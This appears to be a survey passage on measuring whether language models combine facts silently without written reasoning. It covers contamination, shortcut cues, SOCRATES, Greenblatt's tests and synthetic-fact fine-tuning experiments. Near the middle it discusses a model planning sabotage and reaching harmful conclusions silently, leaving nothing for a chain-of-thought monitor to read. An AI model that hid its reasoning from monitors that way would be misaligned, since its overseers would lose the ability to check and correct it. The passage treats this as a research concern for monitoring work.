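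When a model's training data is secret, a tester can check for memorized questions by giving the model the beginning of a question and seeing whether it writes the rest. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied this test to MATH-500. One question asks how many integers n greater than 1 make 2²⁴ a perfect nth power. Given the first 40% of this question, Qwen2.5-7B wrote the rest word for word and then solved it, while Llama 3.1 8B continued with a different question about divisors. Given 60% of each question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6% of the set, and Llama did so for 3.8%. Neither model completed any problem from a set released in May 2025, after both models came out.

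Supplying too much of a question can make a model look as if it has memorized the rest. Given 80% of each question, even Llama completed 17.8% of the MATH-500 questions, presumably because the last few words of a mathematics question are often easy to predict. Rewording weakens this test as well. Lan and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math 40% of each GSM8K question and let it try 16 times. It reached the right answer at least once for 39.8% of the original questions and 17.6% of the reworded versions.

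A completion test detects whether a model has memorized a question, but the model may still be unable to recall the answer immediately. Qwen2.5-Math could recite over half of the questions in MATH-500, yet in Lan and colleagues' immediate-answer test, a closely related version scored only 1.6 percentage points higher (8 of 500 questions) with the original numbers than with changed ones. The order of the training text may explain this. Wu and colleagues found that recited questions often led into coherent worked solutions, so the answer probably came after the working in the training text. With a prefilled answer box, the model has to give the answer straight after the question.

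Some trace of memory remained, as the model gave the first token of the right answer an average probability of 0.36 on the original questions and 0.27 on versions with new numbers. If this explanation is right, trivia lists and answer keys, where the answer directly follows the question, are a bigger threat to an immediate-answer test than published solutions are.

### Newly written questions

Questions written after a model's training can't be in its training data. GSM1k consists of newly written school problems, and competitions supply new questions every year. When Wu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each question, it completed the text of 6 of the 30 questions from AIME 2024 and none from AIME 2025.

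A model may have seen a problem even if the problem was published after the model's training cutoff. The published cutoff may cover only the main training data, with the developer later fine-tuning the model on newer material, and a new problem may be a light revision of an old one. New problems can also end up in the training data of later models. GSM1k was new to the models that Lan and colleagues tested, but any model trained since 2024 may have seen it. New competition problems are also too hard for almost any model to answer immediately. Liu and colleagues found that their models rarely had the right answer to AIME problems before writing it out, and a score near zero is little evidence about either memory or silent reasoning.

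A new test set may also differ from the old one in ways unrelated to contamination. When the numbers in both sets were changed, Qwen2.5-Math answered 33.2% of the GSM8K training problems without writing out steps, but only 22.2% of the GSM1k problems. It hadn't trained on either altered version, so recall of stored answers can't explain the 11-point gap. GSM1k may be harder, or training on GSM8K may have helped with similar problems. Someone who compared the original sets directly would attribute this gap to memorized answers too.

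*Hubble* supports the idea that training on some test questions can raise scores on others. On one of its tests, the clean model scored close to zero, while models that had seen some of the questions scored above 50% even on questions that had not been inserted into their training data. When this happens, the leak also raises scores on altered or held-out questions, so comparing them with the originals understates its effect. Lan and colleagues found no such spillover when they trained on half of a question set and tested on the other half.

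### Randomly generated arithmetic

A random generator can produce arithmetic problems just before the test. Wu and colleagues built a generator that combines numbers up to 100, and their fractions, squares and cubes, into expressions of 1 to 20 operations. With the standard chat format, the Qwen2.5 models' accuracy fell gradually as the expressions grew longer, as one would expect if they were calculating. Baherwani and colleagues also generated their nested arithmetic and four-digit multiplication problems.

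The generator needs a large range of problems to draw from. There are only 8,100 pairs of two-digit numbers to multiply, so a model could have memorized all the answers, whereas there are 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers. Baherwani and colleagues chose four digits for their difficulty instead, because most models solve over 90% of three-digit problems without writing out steps, while even the strongest can't solve five-digit ones that way.

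Problem generators start from a number called a seed, and the same program with the same seed produces the same problems every time. Baherwani and colleagues used a fixed seed for each task and published the one for multiplication, 12345. This lets others reproduce the test and gives every model the same 1,000 problems, but it also makes the generated set a fixed test. If someone runs the program and posts the problems with their answers, or a log of a model's replies, those pages can end up in the training data of later models. A developer who uses the same program to make practice problems without changing the seed would train on the test itself. The scores in the paper are unaffected because the models existed before the seed was public, but a future model's score on those 1,000 problems will be harder to trust.

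Drawing new problems with a fresh random seed removes this risk. Two independent draws of 1,000 four-digit multiplications share, on average, about 0.01 problems. A new draw adds a little noise, moving a score near 70% by about 1.5 points (one standard error). To compare models, a tester can run them all on one fresh draw, publish the seed afterwards and never use that draw again. Factual questions can't be regenerated this way, because a fact such as Scarlett Johansson's birth year is fixed. The nearest substitute is to teach the model invented facts.

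Even if test problems are newly generated from a fresh random seed, a model may have practiced heavily on problems of the same kind. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) uses the term "task contamination" for cases where a benchmark's training examples are in a model's training data, and treats leaked test questions as a separate, more severe problem. It argues that a model that has seen three problems of a certain type may have to reason through a fourth, but that after 10,000 it can solve the next one by completing a familiar pattern. Lan and colleagues instead hold that a model that can solve unseen variants has learned the underlying problem.

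Lan and colleagues' view is more useful to someone who relies on reading a model's reasoning. A model that has practised four-digit multiplication until it no longer needs written steps really can multiply silently. But its score is only weak evidence of how well it reasons silently on problems it hasn't practised, even if they look no harder.

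## Shortcuts: right answers that need no intermediate step

A model can answer a new two-hop question correctly without finding the bridge entity. For the Olympics question, a stored association between Scarlett Johansson and the United States is enough, and the model could have learned it from many pages because she is American. A shortcut is any statistical cue like this that yields the right answer without the intermediate step. Writing new questions helps against contamination but doesn't remove shortcuts, because a new question about Johansson still includes her name, and the model still has the same associations with it.

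### How a model can skip the bridge

In a subject–object shortcut, a model links the head entity (the subject) directly to the answer (the object). *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), a study of individual neurons in three small models, uses 20 two-hop chains, including one from the Eiffel Tower to France to Paris. The model has to name the capital of the country where the tower stands. Because the tower is in Paris, that is the city a model would most likely name even if it had never connected the tower with France.

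With a relation–object shortcut, the model doesn't need the head entity because the rest of the question has one very common answer. For example, a question might ask which country hosted the Summer Games in the year a famous person was born. The United States hosted four of the 30 Summer Games held between 1896 and 2024, so a model that always answers "United States" would be right for 13% of the Games. If the test covers only people now in their thirties and early forties, the relevant Games are the five held between 1980 and 1996. The United States hosted two of them, so if the birth years are spread evenly over those five, the same answer is right 40% of the time. A model that can combine the facts for 20% of such questions and answers "United States" to the rest would score 52%.

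A cue can also sit inside a name. The question "What is the capital of the country that is home to the University of Copenhagen?" contains its own answer. A Japanese surname is a weaker cue, which makes Tokyo a good guess for the capital of a person's home country even if the model knows nothing about the person. A program that checks whether the answer appears in the question will find the first cue but miss the second.

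Models also take shortcuts in arithmetic. Pan and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Lin and others in which models treated the numbers and operations in a calculation as if their order didn't matter. Given x = 9, y = x − 4 and z = y − 2, a model can subtract the smaller numbers from the largest and get z = 3 without working out y. If y = 4 − x instead, this shortcut gives the wrong answer. Accuracy collapsed when Lin and others shuffled the order of the statements, so the earlier scores had come from fixed templates in which the shortcut worked. In another study that Pan and colleagues cite, models given prompts with irrelevant facts guessed superficially plausible answers, and they looked up the intermediate entities in order only after further training.

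Shortcuts can also cause problems outside testing, when developers edit a model. Suppose a developer changes Johansson's birth year in a model to 1988, then asks which country hosted the Games in the year she was born. A model that works out the year first should now answer South Korea, while a model that links Johansson directly to the host country will still answer the United States. Pan and colleagues report that Ju and others traced failed edits of this sort to "shortcut neurons", which link the first entity in a chain directly to the last.

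### How Yang and colleagues built SOCRATES

Yang and colleagues released the SOCRATES dataset in 2024 and revised the paper in 2025. They designed the dataset so that none of these cues could easily explain a right answer.

They first chose the relations, because some pairs of relations make shortcuts likely whatever names are used. Asking for the capital of the country where a landmark stands is a poor choice, since pages about landmarks often mention the capital. Asking about an event in the year a person was born is safer, because the person and the event usually have no other connection.

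They then searched for each question's head and answer entities in a corpus of 4.8 billion documents, a proxy for the training data that most developers keep secret. They removed any question whose two entities appeared together in even one document. This step would remove the Johansson question, their example of the problem. They also removed cases in which part of a name might give the answer away.

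The next check runs the models on ablated prompts, which are questions with a part cut out. Cutting the person from the Olympics question leaves something like "the Summer Olympics were hosted in the country of", and cutting the relation leaves Johansson's name and the Olympics without mentioning her birth year. If a model still gives the right answer, it didn't need the missing part, so the question is no evidence that this model can combine the two facts. The outcome can differ between models, since one may be more likely than another to answer "United States" by default.

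Ablated prompts and the corpus search partly make up for each other's gaps. Ablated prompts require no knowledge of the training data, so they can expose a link that the search missed, but they don't show why the model succeeded or failed. A model that sees only a name and the word "Olympics" may guess the right country by luck or supply the birth year on its own. In both cases the tester discards a question that the model might have answered by real composition. A cue may also work only when the whole question is present, so ablated prompts can miss it. Karmim and colleagues make a related criticism of an earlier study by Biran and others, which filtered out shortcuts based on the models' behaviour but left open whether the two facts had appeared together in training.

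Yang and colleagues excluded replies that stated the bridge before the answer and scored each model only on the pairs of facts it had learned.

### What the filter did to the scores

Compositional Celebrities, the set that Press and colleagues introduced along with the compositionality gap, was built without such filters. Yang and colleagues found that 85.3% of its questions were exposed to shortcuts. One question asks for the calling code of Frida Kahlo's birthplace. The bridge is Mexico and the answer is +52, but a contact page for the Frida Kahlo Museum would print her name next to a telephone number that starts with +52.

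Models scored about a third as well on shortcut-free questions as on shortcut-prone ones. Pan and colleagues conclude from this drop that much of the apparent reasoning ability "is illusory", which is a stronger claim than the comparison supports. Head and answer entities that appear in the same document tend to be famous. Models recall famous facts more readily and have seen them in more contexts, so they may also be better at combining them. Some of the drop could come from the shortcut-free questions using more obscure facts. Only a comparison of shortcut-prone and shortcut-free questions with equally familiar facts and the same relations would separate this effect from the loss of shortcuts.

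GPT-4o's latent composability on SOCRATES was only 7.6%, but it answered 92.8% correctly when it could write out its steps. Badly worded questions or wrong reference answers therefore can't explain the low figure, which had to do with answering at once.

In the neuron study with the Eiffel Tower, three small models, with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, knew nearly all the single facts and answered 11 or 12 of the 20 composed questions correctly. That rate of 55% to 60% is more than seven times GPT-4o's on SOCRATES, but it doesn't mean that the small models are better at combining facts. The 20 chains use very famous names, and several of the answers are easy to guess. Some of the errors suggest real first hops, since the models often gave the bridge as their answer, for example "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country. But we can't tell from the score alone which right answers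 the models composed and which they guessed.

### Countries, years and the pooled score

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's low overall score on SOCRATES mostly reflects the year questions, because there are so many more of them.

| Bridge entity | Questions | Share of the set | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 6,975 | 96.4% | 6.7% |
| Country | 166 | 2.3% | 82.6% |
| Other | 91 | 1.3% | – |
| All | 7,232 | 100% | 8.4% |

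A pooled score is a weighted average in which each type of question counts in proportion to its number:

pooled score = sum over types of (share of questions × score on that type)

The year questions contribute 0.964 × 6.7 = 6.5 points to the pooled score and the country questions contribute 0.023 × 82.6 = 1.9 points, for a total of 8.4. The shares among the questions counted for Claude differ a little, because it didn't know every fact. If Claude lost all ability to combine facts through a country, the pooled score would fall by less than two points, and a two-point gain on year questions would hide the loss.

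Claude's separate scores on country and year questions are more useful than any average of them. Claude would score 45% on equal numbers of each, but that figure is no more correct than 8.4%, since there is no particular reason to want such a test. Someone deciding whether to rely on a model's written reasoning cares about the combinations of facts that come up in the model's actual work, and neither figure comes from a mix of questions chosen to match that work.

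The filter probably causes the imbalance. Texts about a person often mention their country and its capital, language and currency, so the co-occurrence search removes most questions that go through a country. A person's name seldom appears with unrelated events from the year of their birth, so questions that go through a birth year are more likely to remain.

It is less clear why countries are so much easier. A model may retrieve someone's nationality in earlier layers than their birth year, which would leave more layers for the second lookup. It may also have learned more facts about each country than about each year. Or some shortcuts may remain, since a name can hint at a country in ways that a search for shared documents would not find. The high score for countries therefore needs more checking than the lower score for years.

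The mix of questions can change both a model's score and how it compares with other models. In his tests of 2-hop questions, Greenblatt tried a subset that leaned towards facts he thought more salient, mostly about chemical elements and the order in which US states joined the union. Claude Opus 4 rose from 31% to 52%, while Gemini 3 Pro fell from 60% to 53%. The gap shrank from 29 points to one, although the models and the method, which included the numbers 1 to 300 as filler, were the same. Greenblatt tentatively attributes this to Gemini 3 Pro being much better at recalling obscure award winners, whom the subset left out. The rise for Opus 4 also supports the suspicion that familiar facts are easier to combine, even without a shortcut, though the subset also had fewer kinds of question.

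### Does the filter remove too much, or too little?

Two names can appear in the same document for reasons unrelated to the question. One of Greenblatt's questions asks which element has an atomic number equal to the number of representatives Colorado has in the US House. Colorado has eight, so the answer is oxygen. Colorado and oxygen must appear together on many pages about hiking at high altitude, so the rule behind SOCRATES would throw the question out, even though it seems very unlikely that a model uses that association to answer it.

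Co-occurrence doesn't prove that a model used a shortcut, so the figure of 85.3% is not the share of Compositional Celebrities answers that came from shortcuts. Yang and colleagues write only that models "may have developed shortcuts". They exclude questions whose entities might have appeared together because a right answer to one could come from either a shortcut or reasoning. This shrinks their sample by removing some harmless questions, but keeping questions that allow shortcuts would undermine every success they report.

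The harder objection is that the filter may remove exactly the questions that models have learned to answer by combining facts. If a network gets better at combining facts about people who appear in many connections in its training text, a test set restricted to unconnected pairs will underestimate how well it handles the rest. Karmim and colleagues' experiment is relevant because they controlled which facts appeared together. They trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy among the others. For some of these people, the training text also contained sentences that combined two facts, while the others appeared only in single-fact sentences.

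Models trained on sentences that combined two facts without naming the bridge, like "the birthday of X's friend is 3 May", later correctly answered 54% to 76% of two-hop questions about the people in those sentences. When the combined sentences always named the friend, accuracy was about 2%. For people who appeared only in single facts, accuracy stayed at 1% to 2% under all nine training formats.

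Exposure to combined facts made the difference, but this may not support the objection. A sentence about the birthday of X's friend that doesn't name the friend links X directly to the birthday, and the models could have learned this link without learning to look up the friend. The failure of the sentences that did name the friend supports this explanation, as does the failure on three-hop questions, where accuracy stayed at 1% to 2% throughout. Karmim and colleagues also suggest that the training produced associations with particular people instead of a reusable way of combining facts. In this experiment, a co-occurrence filter would remove the sort of exposure that produces shortcuts. However, the models were small and their world was artificial, and Karmim and colleagues leave open whether related facts that naturally share long documents could teach real composition.

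For now, a high score on SOCRATES is good evidence that a model can combine some facts without writing steps. A low score shows that the model fails on pairs that rarely or never appear together in text, and that result shouldn't be generalized to the much larger number of pairs that do.

A proxy corpus also can't cover everything a closed model was trained on. Developers may use licensed books, private data or text written by other models, none of which is necessarily among the 4.8 billion documents. Yang and colleagues address the problem partly with a web search for the two entities, which reaches pages that the fixed corpus lacks. Finding a shared page shows that a link was available, but finding none is weaker evidence, because search engines don't index everything, may not show every match and don't cover private data. The ablated prompts provide a second check that doesn't depend on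 any corpus.

Hidden documents can only add successes, so they could explain at most 6.7 points of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on year questions. The finding that the model mostly fails on these questions stands however much private data Anthropic used. Hidden documents could explain much more of its 82.6% on country questions, which is based on at most 166 questions and on the type of fact for which stray links are most likely.

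### New combinations of real facts

The SOCRATES paper tested models from 2024 or earlier, so its scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. Running newer models on the same questions would bring back the problem of contamination, since the questions may be in the training data of models trained after the paper came out. For his January 2026 set, Greenblatt instead joined real facts that no writer would have a reason to put together.

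One of his questions asks who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year 1900 plus the atomic number of rubidium. Rubidium is element 37, and Roger Martin du Gard won in 1937. A model can know both facts well but is very unlikely to have seen text that connects rubidium with the novelist. Other questions start from Tupac Shakur's age at death or Michigan's number of representatives, and ask for a Miss America winner, a state motto or an element.

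As a check on guessing, Greenblatt points to Claude Haiku 3.5, a small model that should guess about as well as its larger relatives but scored very low on the two-hop questions. Opus 4.5 answered 96.8% of the questions correctly with written reasoning, so the questions are sound.

The design of his templates protects against shortcuts, but some templates protect better than others. Of the ten two-hop examples he lists, three start from a number given in the question. One asks for the motto of the 35th state to join the union, West Virginia, and any encyclopedia article on that state gives both its place in the order and its motto. Another asks on what day of the month the Best Actress winner for a film released in 1966 was born, and a biography of Elizabeth Taylor contains the film, the year and her birthday. Yang and colleagues' filter would probably remove such questions. Models may not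 have answered them by shortcut, but a separate score for the questions that begin with an element or a person's age would be more convincing than the total.

GPT-4 scored 9.7% on the whole of Greenblatt's set, close to GPT-4o's score on SOCRATES. The models and questions differ, but this is some evidence that Greenblatt's set isn't much easier. Even without filler, Opus 4 scored 17% and Gemini 3 Pro 46%. An easier mix of questions probably doesn't explain the increase, because many of the questions have a year as the bridge, and the models of 2024 nearly always failed on that type. Progress has been uneven, with Opus 4 doing better than the later Opus 4.5.

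When Greenblatt asked for the sum of two numerical facts, Opus 4.5 was right 85.7% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 89.0%. On a harder set, which asked for the element whose atomic number is that sum, they scored 7.3% and 36.0%. Opus 4.5 could usually find the sum but rarely the element, even though it easily names an element when the question gives the atomic number. Its 7.3% is also not far above what lucky guessing might achieve, so it is weak evidence that the model can reason silently through three steps.

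Some recent tests have a higher floor. In one of the tasks that Brauer and colleagues used to test filler, the model must find a name and then give one of its letters, such as the last letter of the capital of the Indian state of Haryana (Chandigarh). A subject–object shortcut is unlikely here, because Haryana has no useful link to the letter h. But guessing can work on some of the questions. Some use the name of a chemical element, and about 70% of the elements have English names that end in m. A model that had learned only this would do very well on questions about the last letter of an element's name. This is less of a problem for the gain from filler, which Brauer and colleagues wanted to measure, than for the score itself, because a fixed guess would be right equally often with and without filler.

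The newest evidence concerns GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. The post *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning without…* (2026) reports that Astra is much better at multi-hop questions without a chain-of-thought than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. On a selected set of problems, Sol did badly on all of them, while Astra did well on some, passably on others and badly on the rest. Because the problems were chosen to be instructive, the results give an idea of Astra's limits but can't be used to estimate its success rate.

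Novel combinations stay novel only until someone publishes them with their answers, because later models may train on them. To prevent this, the version of the post on Astra on the forum LessWrong omits the correct reasoning and answers and links to a separate site that has them. Greenblatt removed the question files for his fact-addition tests from the public code and asked readers not to post them, though anyone can regenerate them with the program.

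A reader of Greenblatt's post asked why it matters whether a model can combine unrelated facts, since a model planning sabotage would probably have met the relevant facts together in training. Greenblatt agreed that the information such a model needs would be much more closely associated than the hops in his questions. He regards poor results on multi-hop tests as a sign of a more general weakness in what a network can do in one pass. Shortcut-free scores are still of limited use for monitoring, because a direct link between two related facts, which would spoil a test of reasoning, lets a model in use reach its conclusion without writing any step for a monitor to read. A model that fails to combine facts about rubidium and the Nobel Prize may therefore still reach a harmful conclusion silently if people often discuss the facts behind it together.

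Even strange combinations of real facts can't fully settle the narrower question of whether a model can find and use an intermediate result, because the model may have read text that links the head entity directly to the answer. Balesni and colleagues removed this doubt by teaching models invented facts, so no earlier text could have contained that link.

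## Invented facts: a clean test that can miss real ability

A model can't have memorized anything about a person who doesn't exist. Suppose a tester invents a man called Russ and teaches a model, in separate documents, that he is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. No earlier text connects this Russ with Showing, so if the model immediately names Showing when asked where Russ's spouse was born, it must have combined the two facts itself. Researchers call such inventions synthetic facts and teach them by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on a small set of new texts.

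Testers who use invented facts know exactly what they taught the model and don't need the search through billions of documents that SOCRATES relied on. But a wrong answer is harder to interpret, because the way the model learned the facts may have caused it. Balesni and colleagues ran four experiments with invented facts and got conflicting results.

| How the model met the two facts | Immediate two-hop answers |
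|---|---|
| Two invented facts in separate documents | At chance |
| The same, with training meant to help | At chance |
| Two invented facts in one document, or in the prompt | Above zero |
| One invented fact and one real fact | About 20% right |

### Two facts in separate documents

The strictest experiment used 693 invented chains like the one from Russ to Hay to Showing. Balesni and colleagues wrote 30 paraphrases of each fact, so that the models would learn the fact and not just one wording of it. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o. They also trained the models on the two-hop questions for some of the chains, both with written steps and with an immediate answer, and tested them on the other chains.

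The models recalled the single facts perfectly and did well on the two-hop questions when they could write out their steps. When they had to answer at once, they were at chance. Misunderstanding the format can hide a model's ability, but that probably didn't happen here, because each test question followed 20 solved examples. For the open models, the software also blocked every token that didn't belong to a possible answer, so they couldn't write out steps.

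Accuracy can hide partial learning, because a model may raise the probability of the right answer without making it the most likely one. So Balesni and colleagues also measured the loss, which falls as the model gives the right answer more probability, and compared it with the loss on the same questions with their answers shuffled. The two were about equal, so the models showed no measurable preference for the correct birthplace, such as Showing, over the birthplace of somebody else's spouse.

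Balesni and colleagues left out the examples with written steps from the training data, and then all the two-hop examples. Both changes damaged the models' written reasoning, but the immediate answers stayed at chance.

Balesni and colleagues tested whether the models failed because fine-tuning had stored the facts in the wrong order, with Hay's birthplace in lower layers than Russ's marriage. The models still failed when forced to store the facts in the right order.

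They also tried to train the network to find the bridge internally. They added a term to the training objective,

total loss = ordinary language-modelling loss + c × bridge loss

where c sets the weight of the addition. In one version, the bridge loss was low when the network's internal state, read out as if it were a prediction, gave "Hay". In the other, it was low when the state resembled the vector that represents "Hay" as an input. The bridge loss fell to zero on the training chains but stayed poor on new ones, so the networks had memorized each bridge instead of learning to look bridges up. Two-hop accuracy did not improve.

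This is weak evidence that no such training could work. As Balesni and colleagues point out, their extra term rewarded the network for finding the bridge but not for using it in another lookup. They also tried only two of the many forms an internal "Hay" might take.

### Facts that share a document or a prompt

Immediate answers improved when both facts in a chain always appeared in the same training document, but the improvement may not come from reasoning. If Showing regularly follows Russ in a document, the model can learn to connect the two directly, without using Hay. This is the same subject–object shortcut, created here by how the experimenters arranged the training documents.

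Balesni and colleagues tested how well the result held when other text separated the two facts. Adding remarks about the couple, such as their heights and love of climbing, made little difference. Inserting the facts from three other chains lowered accuracy to about 5%. With ten other chains, accuracy fell to chance, though the loss was still lower for the correct answers than for shuffled ones.

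In the paper's forum discussion, a reader pointed out that the same-document experiment lacked a baseline. A model might have learned only that Russ belongs with the cities in his document. With three other chains, the document has four cities, so a model that picked one of them at random would be right 25% of the time. Its loss would also be lower on correct answers than on shuffled ones, since most shuffled answers come from other documents. Neither result therefore shows that the model followed the chain. Balesni and colleagues agreed that they should have included this baseline and that success here probably doesn't count as true reasoning.

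The reader then reran the experiment with three other chains and a different random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made during training. Accuracy was about 25%, compared with the 5% average that Balesni and colleagues had reported across three seeds. The reader took this as evidence of real two-hop reasoning and suggested that training sometimes strengthens a memorizing mechanism and sometimes a reasoning one. But a model that remembered a document perfectly and picked from it at random would also get exactly 25%.

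The reader later proposed a better check, counting how often the model gives a wrong city from the right document. If the model only remembers the document, it should name the three wrong cities, in total, three times as often as the right one. A model that is right 25% of the time and names one of the other three cities 75% of the time has therefore shown no reasoning. If it is right 25% of the time but names one of the other three only 10% of the time, it has probably used the link through Hay.

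When results vary from 5% to 25%, three seeds are too few to support a claim of inability, even with the right baseline.

Putting the facts in the prompt avoids fine-tuning. Balesni and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B eleven chains in random order, one of which answered the question, and again found accuracy above zero when the model answered immediately. Here too, zero is the wrong comparison, because a model that picked one of the eleven cities at random would be right 9% of the time. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?* that language models tend to guess like this when the prompt includes distracting premises. A three-layer network they trained on the task also guessed at random for a long time, then suddenly reached 100% accuracy.

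Larger networks trained from scratch have done little better. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested one of the simplest possible versions. The prompt gave three people's birth years, three statements that someone was born in the same year as someone else, and a question to answer in a single pass. Guessing gives 33.3%. After training on a trillion tokens of general text, most of the models with 8 billion parameters did not reliably beat that. The transformers among them reached about 50%, but most of this advantage disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text were added to the prompt.

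### One invented fact and one real fact

The strongest positive evidence comes from tests that join an invented fact to a real one. Balesni and colleagues taught Llama 3 8B that the favourite programming language of a fictional person, Nadia Hassan-Virtanen, is Scala, which the model already knew about from ordinary training. They then asked it who created Nadia's favourite language or when it was released. The study used 17 sets of about 20 such facts, on subjects including countries and programming languages, and trained a separate model on each set with three seeds.

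The models answered more than 99% of the questions about the invented facts and about 65% of the questions about the real ones. They answered roughly 20% of the two-hop questions immediately. That looks low, but latent composability counts only the questions whose two facts the model knows. If knowing one fact is independent of knowing the other, the ceiling is

0.99 × 0.65 ≈ 0.64

and the share of answerable questions that the models composed is

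0.20 ÷ 0.64 ≈ 0.31

The assumption of independence hardly matters here, because the invented facts are known almost perfectly and the ceiling therefore has to lie between 64% and 65%. The 31% is still an approximation, because it comes from dividing one average by another instead of checking each question, and accuracy varied widely between subjects.

A model could get some of the 20% by naming a typical year for a programming language without using Nadia. Accuracy alone can't rule this out, but the models' loss was much lower on the real answers than on shuffled ones, and guessing a typical year would do equally well on both. The models must therefore have connected Nadia to the properties of Scala, and no text could have taught them that connection.

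Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, had shown the same kind of success earlier, whether the invented fact came first or last in the reasoning. They taught OLMo-7b, an open model, that an invented person, John Doe, lives in Tokyo, and tested whether it would infer that people in his city speak Japanese. In a second dataset, where the invented fact came last, the model learned that the mayor of Tokyo is John Doe and had to name the mayor of the city that contains the Senso-ji temple.

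They ranked all the possible answers by the probability the model gave each one and recorded the position of the correct answer, rather than counting right answers. The correct answer moved towards the top in both datasets. This measure is more lenient than the one behind Balesni and colleagues' 20%, since the correct answer can rise a lot in the ranking before the model ever gives it.

Feng and colleagues also found that success depends on details of training that a tester could easily get wrong:

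- Training only the early layers let the model use an invented fact as the first hop but not as the second, and training only the late layers did the reverse.
- When they also trained the model on conclusions drawn from invented facts, it learned to draw such conclusions only if the facts didn't all come after the conclusions.
- The effect often appeared only at certain learning rates, the setting that controls how much each training step changes the weights.

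Balesni and colleagues tuned their learning rate carefully for this reason. In preliminary tests, neither the learning rate, the number of passes through the data nor the paraphrasing explained why models failed to combine two invented facts but could combine an invented fact with a real one.

### From a curse to a capability

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) first published these experiments as *The Two-Hop Curse*, with a subtitle claiming that models trained on A→B and B→C "fail to learn A→C". The name echoed the reversal curse, an earlier finding that a model trained on "A is B" often can't answer questions that start from B. In the revised version, they dropped "curse" from the title and concluded that language models are "undeniably capable of latent two-hop reasoning".

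The paper still reports the failure with two invented facts. One clean success overturned its first conclusion, since that is enough to refute a claim of inability. The first version had already described above-chance performance on invented facts as undeniable evidence of latent reasoning. In the forum discussion, Balesni and colleagues accepted that they might have "over-updated a bit" afterwards. They had expected to find something like the reversal curse and were surprised not to.

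Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, reran the experiment that joins an invented fact to a real one, with 1,380 questions. Llama 3 8B answered 17% correctly and Qwen2.5-7B answered 11%, against ceilings of 67% and 66%, so Llama reached about a quarter of its ceiling and Qwen about a sixth. Shi still describes this as reproducing the curse, although the Llama figure is close to the 20% that Balesni and colleagues present as proof of the ability. These scores are more than enough to show that silent composition happens, but far too low to rely on it.

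### The bridge as output and as input

Balesni and colleagues suggest that the failure occurs because the bridge plays two roles. Learning that Russ is married to Hay teaches the network to produce "Hay" as an output, while learning that Hay was born in Showing teaches it to look up a birthplace when it reads "Hay" as an input. To answer the two-hop question immediately, the network has to use its own internal output as the input to the second lookup, and nothing in the training made the two forms match. Writing "Hay" down removes the mismatch because the network can then read the name as an input.

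When a forum reader asked why real facts escape the mismatch, Balesni and colleagues replied that they had no good explanation. They thought a model might need to be trained on many facts that include the bridge, both as the answer and as the subject. Another reader suggested that a model doesn't need to form a concept of Hay if Hay appears in only two of its training facts, whereas it already has a concept of Scala. Months later, the same reader reported small experiments in which models learned to match elements such as countries, colours and animals, and were then tested on pairings that had not been in training. A model from the open Pythia family succeeded, while Gemma 3 1B, fine-tuned with a method that changes only a small add-on to the weights, failed.

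The successes described so far fit this idea. The bridge was a real thing such as Scala in Balesni and colleagues' experiment, and a real city in both of Feng and colleagues' datasets. The failures with separate documents all had an invented bridge, but they also had two invented facts, so the experiments don't show which difference matters. A test with two invented facts about a real bridge would help to separate them. The model might learn that Nadia's favourite language is Scala and, in another document, that an invented Mr Okafor runs the Scala users' club. If it could then name the person who runs the users' club for Nadia's favourite language, the problem would lie with unfamiliar bridges, not fine-tuned facts.

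Experiments on small networks trained from scratch suggest a different explanation, that what matters is whether a fact has ever been part of a two-hop example. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, found that such networks could learn to combine facts, but only through grokking, in which a network memorizes its training examples and begins to generalize only after much more training. Even after grokking, the networks failed to combine facts that had not appeared in their two-hop training examples, though they did succeed on unfamiliar cases when the task was to compare two things instead of chaining facts.

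*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* narrows the failure to the second hop. An eight-layer network learned all its single facts, but only some of them also appeared in two-hop training examples. After long training, it could answer two-hop questions whose first fact had never appeared in a two-hop example, as long as the second fact had. When the second fact had appeared only on its own, accuracy stayed near chance.

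This pattern matches both of Balesni and colleagues' main results. Ordinary text probably contains many phrases like "the creator of the language that…", which would give a model practice in using facts about Scala as a second hop. The facts about Hay in the test chains had never been used that way. But the pattern doesn't match the case where Feng and colleagues made the invented fact about Tokyo's mayor the second hop and the model still ranked the right answer higher.

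The small-network studies don't fully agree either. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* found evidence that a network has to learn each fact twice to answer two-hop questions immediately, but only once if it can write out the steps. In the forum discussion, one of the paper's researchers added that both facts had to appear in two-hop training questions, one as the first hop and the other as the second. This condition is stricter than requiring practice only on the second hop.

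These networks differ from commercial models in ways that could change the results. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, note that such studies usually train a network to predict only the answer, while a language model learns to predict every token. They designed a network that feeds the bridge into a second round of processing as an input token. When trained to predict only the answer, two of its three variants were almost perfect on questions whose bridge had appeared in no two-hop example. When the network was trained on every token, its accuracy on those questions rose and then fell, although it still recalled both facts. A standard transformer answered almost none of those questions.

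Changing the data can help more. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) adds a trivial task in which the network maps each bridge to itself, so that "Hay" leads to "Hay". In small synthetic settings, this was enough for the network to answer two-hop questions about unfamiliar combinations. This would be expected if the obstacle is a mismatch between the bridge as output and as input, because the extra task forces the network to connect the two. By contrast, *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) found that showing single facts in the position where the second hop occurs was not enough.

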